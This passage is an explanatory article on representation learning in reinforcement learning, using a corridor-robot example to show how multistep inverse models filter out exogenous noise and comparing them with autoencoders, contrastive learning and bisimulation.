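# Multistep inverse models in reinforcement learning: representations that ignore what the agent cannot affect

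## Learning to act from images: observations, states and encoders

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent takes in some information about its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Robots and game-playing programs often get this information as images from a camera or a screen, and these contain many details that don't matter for the agent's choices, such as weather, reflections and people walking past. Multistep inverse models, which predict an agent's action from an earlier and a later image, offer one way to learn a compact description of the world that leaves out such details.

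### A robot in a corridor

In this made-up example, a robot stands in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5 from left to right. It has two actions, left and right. Each moves it one cell, unless an end wall blocks it. Its camera also shows a screen playing a video, a crossing light beyond cell 5 that changes by itself, and a person.

The usual mathematical model for such a situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not change the probabilities of what comes next. The cell number meets this condition for the robot's own movement, because the action right leads from cell 2 to cell 3 however the robot reached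 cell 2.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random with set probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. For tasks that never end, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it with a discount, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite. The value of a policy is its average return, and an optimal policy has the highest value possible. If the robot earns 1 for every step that it begins in cell 5 and nothing elsewhere, the optimal policy is to always go right.

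### From images to states

Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples of a state. Treating the raw readings as the state causes no problems if only a few readings are possible. A camera can produce far too many different images for this, and two images from the same cell will hardly ever match in every pixel.

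In the theory, each observation, which is what the sensors deliver at one time step, therefore comes from a latent (hidden) state. The latent state changes according to T, and an emission function q(x | s) gives the probability of observation x in state s. The agent receives x but never sees s.

So far, nothing guarantees that x contains enough information to determine s. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced the name block MDP for the case in which it does. Their block assumption is that each observation can come from exactly one latent state. The observations then fall into separate blocks, one for each latent state, and a perfect decoding function can map every observation to its state. The assumption fails in a hotel whose third and fourth floors look alike to the camera. It also fails if something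 that matters is hidden behind a pillar, because the agent would then have to remember earlier images. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks severe, but they cite an earlier result that efficient learning is impossible without it if the reward can be any function of the latent state.

Even if a perfect decoder exists, we may not know it, so we train an encoder to approximate it. An encoder is a function, in practice a neural network, that maps an observation to a compact state. Which code it assigns to each state does not matter. For example, an encoder that outputs 17 whenever the robot is in cell 2, and only then, identifies that cell correctly.

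### Why a small state saves data

An agent that starts without knowing T and R has to find them out by trying actions, and it has to do so afresh for every state that it tells apart. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, settled how much experience this takes. Let there be S states and A actions, let the agent act in episodes of H steps, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. To come within ε of the optimal value, the agent needs a number of episodes of the order of

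S × A × H³ / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors. Their algorithm achieves this figure, and in the worst case no algorithm can do better. Twice as many states means twice as many episodes.

If every distinct image counts as a state, the formula is useless, because even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ values, about 10³⁰. Du and colleagues point out that the dependence on the number of observed states is unavoidable without further structure in the problem. The block assumption supplies such structure. Given a perfect decoder, the agent can replace each image with its latent state and use methods that work on small tables. Du and colleagues' algorithm also has to learn the decoder. Under some further conditions on the transitions, the amount of data it needs depends on the number of latent states, the length of an episode and the richness of the class of candidate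 decoders, but not directly on the number of possible images.

Video games illustrate how much the two sizes can differ. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam et al., 2022) gives the example of *Link's Awakening*, a 1993 game that took up 8 megabytes. The 2019 remake plays much the same but takes up 5.8 gigabytes, about 725 times as much. An agent that learned to model every image in the remake would spend nearly all its effort on details that don't affect how the game works.

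### Too coarse and too fine

An encoder with a finite number of codes partitions the observations by grouping images that share a code. One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if any two images that share a code under the first also share a code under the second. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) use the same definition for groupings of states in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the corridor, grouping images by cell number is finer than grouping them into a left half (cells 0 to 2) and a right half (cells 3 to 5). Many pairs of partitions cannot be ranked. For example, an encoder that records only the colour of the light is neither finer nor coarser than one that records only the cell.

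A coarse partition can be useful even when it is slightly wrong. Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that estimates a model from a fixed set of data and then plans with it, and they bounded its loss by the sum of two errors. The approximation error comes from grouping states whose rewards or transitions differ, and more data does not reduce it. The estimation error shrinks with more trials of the least-tried combination of code and action. A finer partition spreads the same trials over more combinations, so a coarse partition may work better than a faithful one when there is little data. As data accumulate, the faithful partition becomes the better choice.

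*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms over-abstraction and under-abstraction for the two ways an encoder can miss the right partition. An encoder over-abstracts when it gives the same code to states that differ in a way that matters. For example, an encoder that reports only which half of the corridor the agent is in cannot distinguish cell 5, where the reward is, from cell 3. An encoder under-abstracts when it gives many codes to a single state, for example by reporting the cell together with the current frame of the video. An encoder that reports the half of the corridor and the video frame does both.

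Both faults occur in methods that researchers use. Bisimulation groups states according to the rewards that follow from them. Efroni and colleagues observe that if the reward is the same everywhere, as it appears to be until the agent first finds some, bisimulation gives every state the same code, which is the most extreme over-abstraction. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the opposite fault with a divided freeway. An encoder that learns by reconstructing its input will have a separate code for every arrangement of cars on the far side of the barrier, though none of those cars can reach the agent.

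Over-abstraction is more dangerous than giving one state several codes. Efroni and colleagues explain that an agent that has merged two different states may stop visiting one of them, and so never discover what lies beyond it. Duplicate codes only make the agent explore the same place more than once, which is tolerable if there are few duplicates. The number of duplicates depends heavily on the kind of noise in the images.

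### Noise that lasts

The correct codes are not given, so an encoder has to learn from a substitute task. It may learn to reconstruct the image from its code, to predict a later image, or to tell genuine pairs of earlier and later images from mismatched ones. The last task is called contrastive learning.

Suppose first that the disturbance is sensor noise, such as the grain in a dark photograph, and that it is independent from one step to the next. The grain in one image contains no information about the next image, so storing it in the code does not improve prediction. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes an experiment in which each observation consists of 102 numbers, of which two are a signal and the other hundred are random distractors, new at every step. An encoder trained with a contrastive objective that linked successive observations kept almost nothing but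 the signal. Its error in recovering the signal was about a hundred times smaller than that of an encoder trained to reconstruct all 102 numbers.

In a video on a wall, unlike in random noise, each frame helps to predict the next. Storing the frame therefore improves the prediction, so training favours keeping it as much as keeping the robot. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of noise in a small grid world where an agent has to find a key. They laid ten coloured diamonds over the image. When the diamonds jumped to random places at every step, adding more of them only slightly lowered the score of an agent whose encoder had learned by predicting later images. When the diamonds moved along fixed paths, that agent did much worse, and one with a contrastive encoder failed completely.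 They suggest the contrastive encoder probably failed because it could solve its task by following the diamonds alone.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, continuously varied how long noise persisted in a simulation of a moving dot and in real footage of a pendulum. With fresh noise in every frame, the dot's position or the pendulum's angle could be read from the learned code about as well as from an encoder trained on the true values. With a noise pattern that stayed fixed throughout a recording, the error rose towards that of random guessing, and neither more recordings nor longer ones helped. They explain that the standard contrastive method compares a frame with frames from other recordings, and a fixed pattern identifies the recording perfectly. Comparing frames only within one recording removed this shortcut, since all of them share the pattern. The largest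 errors then came from noise that changed slowly during a recording, roughly as a video does.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) note in *StarWM* that the pressure on an encoder trained by reconstruction to represent an object is proportional to the area the object covers in the image, whatever its importance, so a large screen will outweigh a small robot. A model that learns from images alone also cannot learn that the screen is irrelevant. *Segment to Focus* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next frame in control tasks with a distracting video get no signal that the agent cannot influence the video, so they use capacity to track it.

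Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved a version of this for systems that learn from robot videos without action labels. These systems compress the change between two frames into a code, then rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code has to carry the later background, because that background is visible only in the later frame. The proof uses the exogenous block MDP, a block MDP whose latent state splits into a part that the agent can affect and a part that evolves regardless of its actions. In the linear case, if the background varies enough, the code in every optimal solution carries information about the background.

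Misra and colleagues use an example that shows how bad the duplication can get. An image shows a square array of identical mazes, each with someone moving about in it, and the agent controls just one of them. Without a record of the actions, it is impossible to tell from the footage which maze that is, so a safe encoder must keep track of them all. With ten positions in each maze, nine mazes have a billion combinations of positions, though ten states would be enough to describe the agent's own maze.

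### Counting the corridor's states

The corridor has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the video is a loop of 1,000 frames, the light is either red or green, and the person is always level with one of the six cells. Each of the robot's six positions can then occur with 1,000 × 2 × 6 = 12,000 combinations of video frame, light colour and person's position, which gives 6 × 12,000 = 72,000 states. If the light runs on a timer, there are more states, because the colour alone doesn't determine when the light will next change.

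An agent that treats all 72,000 observations as different states has to learn 12,000 separate times that moving right leads from cell 2 to cell 3. With two actions per state, it has 144,000 state-action pairs to try. At one action per second, trying each pair once would take 40 hours, even if the robot never repeated a pair. If an encoder reports only the cell, twelve pairs remain, and trying each once would take twelve seconds. By the worst-case formula, the agent then needs 12,000 times less data.

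The six-state encoder predicts the robot's movements perfectly as long as nothing else in the scene can get in its way, but it has no code for a red light or for a person standing in cell 4. The robot's representation must include its own position, but which of the screen, the light and the person may it leave out?

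## Exogenous variables: what the agent cannot affect

The screen, the light and the person in the corridor all change regardless of what the robot does. That alone doesn't mean an encoder may drop them, because the person may still stand in the robot's way. Researchers call variables outside the agent's influence exogenous, but they use the word in two senses, which differ on whether such an obstacle counts.

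### The exogenous block MDP

Efroni and colleagues start from an agent that walks along a path beside a pond. Its camera records ducks, ripples and changing sunlight, which the agent cannot alter and which do not affect its walk. Their model of such situations is the exogenous block MDP, or Ex-BMDP, in which the latent state z consists of an endogenous state s and an exogenous state ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that z = (s, ξ). The two parts must start out independently:

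μ(z) = μ(s) × μ_ξ(ξ)

Here μ gives the probability of each starting state. The two parts must also move independently:

T(z′ | z, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

The factor for s depends on the action a but not on ξ, and the factor for ξ depends on neither s nor a. Under the block assumption, one decoder can recover s perfectly from any observation, and another can recover ξ. The number of endogenous states must be finite, but the exogenous state can take any number of values and follow any transition rule that does not depend on s or a. For example, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses an exogenous state made of random bits that never change during an episode.

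Suppose the robot is in cell 2, the light is red, and a red light turns green with probability 0.1 at each step. The action right is certain to move the robot to cell 3. The probability that the next image shows the robot in cell 3 and a green light is then 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. This product would be wrong if the light's colour affected where the robot lands, if the robot's position or action affected the light, or if one event could affect both, such as a power cut that stops the motors and turns off the light in the same step.

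The reward appears in neither equation. Efroni and colleagues describe the exogenous state in words as something that does not affect the agent's task, but their formal definition makes the reward a function of the whole observation, so it may depend on ξ. They also name a planning method for that case. A later paper by Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, adds the condition that the reward depends only on the endogenous variables. In its model, the state is a list of d variables, and the agent can affect only a few of them and does not know which. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* also lists endogenous rewards separately from the Ex-BMDP.

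### An older, looser definition

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, had a mobile phone network in mind. The operator adjusts settings so that as few customers as possible suffer from low bandwidth. Demand and the weather change regardless of the settings, but they affect the reward. Dietterich and colleagues call part of the state exogenous if the transitions satisfy

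P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | x, e, a)

Their letters clash with those of later papers. They write e for the endogenous state and x for the exogenous one, whereas Lamb and colleagues write e for the exogenous state and x for the observation. With s for endogenous and ξ for exogenous, the condition becomes

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ) × T(s′ | s, ξ, a)

The only difference from the Ex-BMDP is the extra ξ in the last factor, which lets the exogenous part influence the endogenous part. The endogenous part still cannot influence the exogenous part. Every Ex-BMDP satisfies this condition, but many systems that satisfy it are not Ex-BMDPs.

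*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) describes a dam operator who decides how much water to release from a reservoir. The new level is the old level plus the inflow minus the release. If the level is 50 and the operator releases 5, an inflow of 3 leads to a level of 48 and an inflow of 8 to 53. The operator cannot influence the rain, so the inflow is exogenous in the 2018 sense. But it cannot be the exogenous state of an Ex-BMDP, because the next level depends on the inflow as well as on the current level and the release.

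*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses "exogenous" in the looser sense, applying it to customer demand. If a shop has 10 items in stock, orders 5 more and then meets a demand for 8, it has 7 left. Demand is the main thing the shop has to predict, so an encoder should not drop it.

The two traditions also differ on which part of the state makes learning hard. The algorithm of Efroni and colleagues needs a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of endogenous states and does not depend directly on the number of exogenous ones. Maran and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the controllable part, as a dam operator knows how releases change the water level. The agent then has only the exogenous process to learn, and it need not explore because it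 observes that process in the same way whatever it does. The main term of their bound on the total reward lost while learning depends on the number of exogenous states and, apart from logarithmic factors, not on the number of endogenous states or actions. With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, this term is about 32 times smaller than in the bound for a standard algorithm that does not exploit the structure.

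Liang and colleagues object that earlier methods which filter out the exogenous process give worse policies, since they may discard useful information. This is true of an agent that ignores the rain, but not of an agent in an Ex-BMDP whose reward depends only on s, because ξ then affects neither its movements nor its reward. The objection also doesn't apply well to the 2018 method of Dietterich and colleagues, which removes a part of the reward that the agent cannot influence but keeps the exogenous state as an input to the remaining problem.

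### Three properties of a variable

The disagreement is easier to follow if we ask three things about each variable. Can the agent affect it? Does it affect what the agent's actions do? Does the reward depend on it? Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, use the first two to divide the state into three groups of variables, with the transitions

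p(y′ | y, w, a) × p(w′ | w) × p(e′ | e)

The variables y are controllable. The variables w are uncontrollable but control-relevant, because they influence how y changes. The variables e are control-irrelevant. The two definitions of exogenous differ only in how they classify w. In an Ex-BMDP, w belongs to the endogenous state, so s = (y, w) and ξ = e. Under the 2018 definition, w and e are both exogenous.

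The person in the corridor could belong to any of these groups. Someone behind a glass wall belongs to e. Someone who walks up and down without noticing the robot, but can block it, belongs to w. Someone who steps aside when the robot comes near belongs to y, because the robot affects where they stand.

This division does not depend on the reward. In the table below, the robot earns a reward whenever it presses right in cell 5 while the crossing light is green.

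| Variable | Can the robot affect it? | Does it change what actions do? | Does the reward depend on it? | In an Ex-BMDP | In the 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cell | yes | yes | yes | endogenous | endogenous |
| Box that the robot can push | yes | yes | no | endogenous | endogenous |
| Lamp that the robot can switch on | yes | no | no | endogenous | endogenous |
| Door that opens at random | no | yes | no | endogenous | exogenous |
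| Screen | no | no | no | exogenous | exogenous |
| Crossing light | no | no | yes | exogenous | exogenous |

The lamp is useless for the task, but it has to stay in the endogenous state because its transitions depend on the robot's action. The light is exogenous under both definitions, even though the robot needs it to do its task well. An encoder that keeps only the endogenous state therefore discards the light along with the screen.

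### Walls, boxes and random doors

The representation does not need to encode a wall that never moves, because the wall's effect is already in the transition function, where moving right from cell 5 leads back to cell 5. Suppose that before each run somebody puts up a partition, either between cells 1 and 2 or between cells 3 and 4. The robot cannot move the partition, but the partition's position determines where the robot can go, so it belongs to the endogenous state. Lamb and colleagues treat an obstacle that blocks a robot arm in the same way.

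The partition meets the definition of an Ex-BMDP but breaks Lamb and colleagues' added assumption that the diameter is finite. The diameter is the most steps the agent can need to get from one endogenous state to another by the shortest route. The diameter is infinite here because no sequence of actions leads from a state with the partition in one place to a state with it in the other.

Suppose instead that the robot starts to the left of a box that it can push but not pull. The endogenous state is now the pair of positions, and there are 15 pairs with the robot to the left of the box. Once the box reaches cell 5, the robot can't move it away, so the diameter is again infinite. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes irreversible changes of this kind.

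Now suppose there is a door between cells 2 and 3 that is open with probability 1/2 at every step, whatever the robot does and whatever happened before. The camera shows whether it is open. The robot cannot affect the door, but the door must still be part of the endogenous state, because it determines whether the action right takes the robot from cell 2 to cell 3 or leaves it in cell 2. If s were only the cell and ξ were the door, T(3 | 2, right) would have to be 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed, but T may not depend on ξ. The endogenous state is therefore the pair (cell, door), which has twelve values.

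The equations then hold, but the endogenous transitions are random. From cell 2 with the door open, the action right leads to cell 3, and the door is then equally likely to be open or closed. The transitions would still be random if the door were hidden from the camera. The cell alone would then be enough as a state, but the action right would lead from cell 2 to cell 3 only half the time.

No cleverer split can make this corridor deterministic:

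- Suppose the endogenous state were deterministic. If the robot presses right in cell 2 while the door is closed, the next image shows it in cell 2 with the door either open or closed. Both images follow from the same state and action, so they must have the same endogenous state. The same holds for every other cell, so the endogenous state cannot record the door.
- Right from cell 2 must then lead to a single endogenous state, although the robot sometimes ends up in cell 2 and sometimes in cell 3. So these two cells share an endogenous state.
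- Right leads from cell 3 to cell 4, but from cell 2 it leads back to cell 2 if the door is closed. So cell 4 shares the state as well, and the merging spreads in the same way to both ends of the corridor.
- All six cells now have one endogenous state, which leaves the robot's position to the exogenous part. That is impossible, because the robot's actions change its position.

This matters because most theorems in the field assume deterministic or nearly deterministic endogenous transitions. Efroni and colleagues allow a little randomness. For every state and action, the absolute differences between the true transition probabilities and those of some deterministic model must sum to at most 1/(4SH), where S is the number of endogenous states and H is the episode length. With twelve states and twenty steps, the limit is 1/960, whereas the sum for the random door is 1.

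Lamb and colleagues' definition requires exact determinism. They note that their method can run without it, but that their proof needs it to construct the set of states reachable in a given number of steps. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) also assumes determinism. Efroni, Foster and colleagues do not need it, but their agent receives the state as a list of separate variables and does not have to extract them from an image.

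### A door on a timer

Suppose the door between cells 2 and 3 is open at every other step instead of at random. If the robot starts in cell 0 and presses right three times, it reaches cell 3 if the door was open at the start, and otherwise it is still in cell 2. The robot cannot affect the door, but the door changes what the robot's actions do, so it is still endogenous. The door's next position is now determined by its current one, so the twelve endogenous states have deterministic transitions.

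The timer makes the dynamics periodic, since each of the twelve states can recur only after an even number of steps. Methods that predict actions several steps ahead can fail on such dynamics. A slower timer also needs more states. If the door stays open for ten steps and then closed for ten, there are 6 × 20 = 120 endogenous states, and the image must show the timer, because the agent can't tell when an open door will close just by seeing that it is open.

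### More than one correct split

Even with a full description of the transitions, there may be several ways to divide the state into endogenous and exogenous parts. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two endogenous states (a and b), two exogenous states (0 and 1) and two actions (stay and move), so the observations are a0, a1, b0 and b1. For instance, a robot could be in cell a or b while a lamp is off (0) or on (1).

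The obvious encoder reports the cell and gives a0 and a1 the same code. Levine and colleagues show that another encoder with two codes is equally valid. It groups a0 with b1 and a1 with b0. This works, for instance, if the lamp alternates at every step:

| Observation | After stay | After move |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | a1 | b1 |
| a1 | a0 | b0 |
| b0 | b1 | a1 |
| b1 | b0 | a0 |

The stay action keeps the code the same under the obvious encoder and changes it under the mixed encoder, while the move action does the reverse. Both encoders have deterministic transitions, and the lamp alternates regardless of the action. If the lamp flickered at random, the mixed encoder's transitions would no longer be deterministic, because stay would lead from a0 sometimes to a0 and sometimes to a1, which have different codes.

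The choice of encoder matters for some tasks. If the robot earns a reward in cell a, the obvious encoder provides all the information the robot needs. The mixed code identifies the cell only in combination with the state of the lamp, which this encoder treats as exogenous. Levine and colleagues criticise earlier work for referring to a single true endogenous state, when a case like this has two of the same size.

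Splits of different sizes are more common, because the definition allows s to contain more than necessary. In the corridor without a door, s could be the cell together with the frame of the 1,000-frame video loop. This split has 6,000 endogenous states with deterministic transitions and satisfies every condition. In a fully deterministic world, s could even be the whole latent state, with a single exogenous state that never changes, and an encoder based on that split would discard nothing.

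Researchers therefore look for a valid split with as few endogenous states as possible. Levine and colleagues make this their explicit aim, and Lee and colleagues describe the endogenous state as "minimal".

To get the smallest split, Levine and colleagues also drop the condition that the two parts start independently. They construct a world with ten observations, where every run starts in one of two of them with equal probability. If the parts must start independently, the only valid encoder gives each observation its own code. Without this condition, five endogenous states are enough, although the endogenous state at the start then reveals the exogenous one. They prefer the smaller encoder because it drops only distinctions the agent has no control over.

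Finding the right split from data is harder still. Efroni, Foster and colleagues point out that if an action has only a small effect on a variable, establishing whether the variable is exogenous may take too much data. For example, if the robot's movements changed the probability that the light turns green by one part in a thousand, detecting this reliably would take on the order of a million trials. Their algorithm doesn't classify every variable. It builds up a set of variables that it can show to be endogenous, and stops when these are enough for the agent to reach every endogenous state about as often as it could with all the endogenous variables.

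## Why predicting actions filters out exogenous noise

Testing variables one by one is a slow way to find the exogenous ones. An encoder can instead learn to leave them out, without anyone naming them, if they are no help in its training task. Predicting the agent's own action is such a task. An inverse model takes the codes of two images, one from the moment before an action and one from k steps later, and outputs a probability for each action the agent might have taken at the first moment. Lamb and colleagues train an encoder f together with an inverse model to make this penalty small:

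−log P(a | f(x), f(x′), k)

Here x is the earlier image, x′ the later one and a the action the agent took. The penalty is zero if the model gave that action probability 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which outputs the true probability of each action given both images, has the lowest possible average penalty. In an Ex-BMDP, its output depends only on the two endogenous states and on k, provided the agent collected the data with an endogenous policy.

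### How the exogenous terms cancel

A policy is endogenous if its action probabilities are the same for any two images that share an endogenous state. A robot that presses left or right at random has such a policy. So does a robot that follows a list of actions fixed before it starts, which is how Efroni and colleagues' algorithm explores.

Let x come from the endogenous state s and the exogenous state ξ, and let x′ come from s′ and ξ′. The first step splits the probability of the later image into three factors:

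P(x′ | x, a, k) = q(x′ | s′, ξ′) × P(s′ | s, a, k) × P(ξ′ | ξ, k)

The middle factor is the probability of reaching s′ from s in k steps if the agent starts with action a and then follows its policy. By the block assumption, only one pair of states (s′, ξ′) can produce x′, so the probability of observing x′ is the probability of reaching that pair times the probability that the pair produces x′. The probability of reaching the pair splits into separate factors for s′ and ξ′ because the two parts of the state transition independently at every step and the agent's later actions depend only on the endogenous state.

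The second step is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an image given an action into the probability of an action given the image. The sum runs over all actions b:

P(a | x, x′, k) = P(x′ | x, a, k) π(a | x) / Σ_b P(x′ | x, b, k) π(b | x)

Since the policy π is endogenous, we can replace π(a | x) by π(a | s). We then insert the three factors. The camera factor q(x′ | s′, ξ′) and the exogenous factor P(ξ′ | ξ, k) appear in the numerator and in every term of the sum. Neither depends on the action, so both cancel:

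P(a | x, x′, k) = P(s′ | s, a, k) π(a | s) / Σ_b P(s′ | s, b, k) π(b | s)

The right-hand side contains no ξ and no pixels. The result holds for every pair of images that can occur k steps apart; for other pairs, the fraction would be zero divided by zero.

Suppose the corridor robot presses buttons at random, starts in cell 1 and is in cell 0 three steps later. If its first move was left, it was in cell 0 with two steps to go, and it ends in cell 0 with probability 1/2. If its first move was right, it was in cell 2, and only left twice brings it to cell 0, with probability 1/4. Suppose also that the surroundings make the change seen in the two images with probability 0.2, and that the camera then produces exactly this image with probability 0.001. The two terms are

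left: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00005
right: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.000025

The first move was therefore left with probability 2/3. Any other values in place of 0.2 and 0.001 would give the same answer.

The argument's only assumption about the exogenous state is that the action does not influence it. Noise that persists over time, such as a video, therefore cancels just as well as random pixel noise, although it harms methods that predict later images. The endogenous and exogenous parts of the state don't need to start out independent, because the earlier image already determines both.

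Efroni and colleagues do need that condition, because their algorithm predicts the sequence of actions that led to an image from that image alone. Suppose the light never changes during a run, and the robot starts in cell 0 when it is red and in cell 5 when it is green. If the robot is in cell 2 three steps later, its last move was right if the light is red and left if it is green. The light then helps to predict the action even though the robot never reacts to it. Efroni and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the two parts start independently and the policy is endogenous, because the parts then remain independent at every later step.

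The predictor also has to know k, as it does in the penalty above. If k varies and the predictor does not know it, the screen can reveal it, since going from frame 200 to frame 203 takes three steps. Knowing k helps predict the action, because a trip from cell 1 to cell 0 certainly began with left if it took one step, but only with probability 2/3 if it took three. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) leaves k out of its objective, although its proof of the filtering result treats a fixed k. In its experiments, giving the predictor k as an input generally lowered scores, though not in every case, so this leak may matter little in practice.

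Because of the cancellation, an encoder that keeps only the endogenous state predicts actions as well as one that keeps the whole image. Training on action prediction alone therefore does not force the encoder to discard the noise, so Lamb and colleagues add a bottleneck. The cancellation also does not show that the encoder needs all of the endogenous state, and with k = 1 it often does not.

### Why other training tasks lack this property

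An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, with no action in its objective, so the noise does not cancel out and storing any visible detail can reduce the loss. In the corridor, recording which of the 1,000 video frames is showing takes about 10 bits, while recording the robot's cell takes about 2.6. Efroni and colleagues warn that such an encoder may memorise this kind of noise in preference to the state, and so lose information the agent needs.

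Contrastive learning fails because of its mismatched pairs, or imposters, whose later image comes from a random moment in the data. The best classifier for spotting them depends on the ratio

[T(s′ | s, a) / ρ(s′)] × [T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ) / ρ(ξ′)]

where ρ gives the overall frequency of a state in the data. In the corridor, an imposter shows the robot in the right cell one time in six, but it shows the right video frame only one time in 1,000. The screen is thus a much better clue than the robot. The exogenous factor does not cancel because the imposter has a different screen from the genuine image. An inverse model compares two actions that could each have led from x to x′, and the screen is the same for both.

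Efroni and colleagues analyse HOMER, an earlier contrastive algorithm that provably works in block MDPs without exogenous noise. If the exogenous state stays fixed during a run, HOMER's criterion separates any two images with different exogenous states, even when their endogenous states are the same. The representation then has one code for each pair of endogenous and exogenous states.

Some newer methods predict the code of the later image instead of the image itself. An encoder trained only on this task can solve it perfectly by giving every image the same code, which is useless. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) prevents this by adding an action-prediction loss, since the action can't be predicted from a constant code. But both losses train the encoder, and the cancellation argument covers only the action-prediction loss.

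Whether methods that predict later codes keep a feature depends on how predictable the feature is. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, placed a patch with two possible values in small synthetic images and varied how often it kept its value from one step to the next. When the encoder was trained to predict later codes, a simple classifier could read the patch's value from the code every time if the patch never changed. If the value was random at each step, the classifier was right only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the encoder was trained by reconstruction, the classifier was always right.

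Bisimulation filters out exogenous noise, but it needs rewards. It groups two states if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. If only cell 5 gives a reward, cell 5 forms its own group. Cell 4 differs from the cells to its left because one move right leads to cell 5, and the same reasoning separates the remaining cells. This gives six groups, one per cell, regardless of what the screen shows. But a robot that has only visited cells 0 to 3 has never seen a reward, so bisimulation puts all its states in one group.

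Bastankhah and colleagues add that even when rewards are available, bisimulation may discard something the agent can control if the current reward doesn't depend on it, so the representation may be useless for the next task. They also found that bisimulation is sensitive in practice to noise that persists over time, because its training relies on predicting later representations.

### When the policy reacts to its surroundings

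The derivation replaced π(a | x) with π(a | s), which is wrong if the agent responds to something exogenous. Suppose the crossing light is set to red or green at random at every step, with probability 1/2 each. The robot presses right with probability 0.9 if the light is green and 0.1 if it is red. It starts in cell 2 and is back there two steps later, so it went either right then left or left then right.

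If the light was green at the start, the first move was to the right with probability 0.9 and to the left with probability 0.1. The second move depends on a new colour, so it is right or left with probability 0.5 each. Right then left has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and left then right has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Given that the robot is back in cell 2, the probability that its first move was to the right is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. If the light was red at the start, the same calculation gives 0.1. If we ignore the light, the probability is 0.5.

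The light now helps to predict the action. For these pairs of images, the average penalty is 1 bit without the light and about 0.47 bits with it. Training will therefore push the encoder to encode the light's colour along with the cell, and a bottleneck that removes only what the prediction does not need will keep the colour. The light is still exogenous, because it has no effect on where the buttons take the robot.

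Methods that predict later images would have no reason to keep this light, since it is fresh noise at every step.

If the light keeps its colour for the whole run, the split of the later image into three factors fails as well, because the light also influences every move between the two images. If a robot gets from cell 1 to cell 0 in three steps, the probability that its first move was left is about 0.53 under a green light and about 0.91 under a red one. If it goes from cell 2 back to cell 2 in two steps, its first move no longer depends on the light, because right then left and left then right are equally likely under either colour.

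Efroni and colleagues prove with a similar two-step example that the filtering result can fail without an endogenous policy. Pendharkar's experiments support this. Pendharkar trained an inverse model on images with a patch that took a random value at each step. With random actions, a classifier could identify the patch's value from the code with only 52 per cent accuracy. When the actions matched the patch, apart from some random exploration, accuracy was 100 per cent. In the same data, accuracy stayed at chance level for a patch that did not influence the actions. In a second environment, accuracy with random actions varied between runs and averaged 60 per cent. Pendharkar attributes this to chance correlations between the actions and the patch, which can occur in any finite dataset.

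### Collecting suitable data

Random actions satisfy the condition but may explore badly. Lamb and colleagues built a maze in which a third of the actions send the agent back to the start. A random agent has a (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2 per cent, chance of taking ten steps without a reset. Their agent instead takes one random action, then plans a route to a rarely visited state using its own learned codes. The encoder learns to predict the random action. The researchers acknowledge that this policy may not be perfectly endogenous, because encoder errors may let exogenous noise affect the plans.

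Bastankhah and colleagues found that Lamb and colleagues' method learns codes that vary with the noise if the policy that collected the data depends even partly on that noise. They propose training the agent to maximize empowerment, its influence over its future states. They prove that reacting to control-irrelevant variables never increases this influence, so at least one optimal policy ignores them. Other policies that react to the noise may do equally well, and the theory excludes them only by assuming that the agent picks the optimal policy whose actions depend least on the state.

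*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) warns that distractors can be correlated with what the agent affects. An inverse model trained on whatever actions the data contain may encode such a distractor as if the agent controlled it. The paper's method replaces the agent's usual policy with random actions, which breaks any link between the distractor and the actions.

### Demonstrations by people

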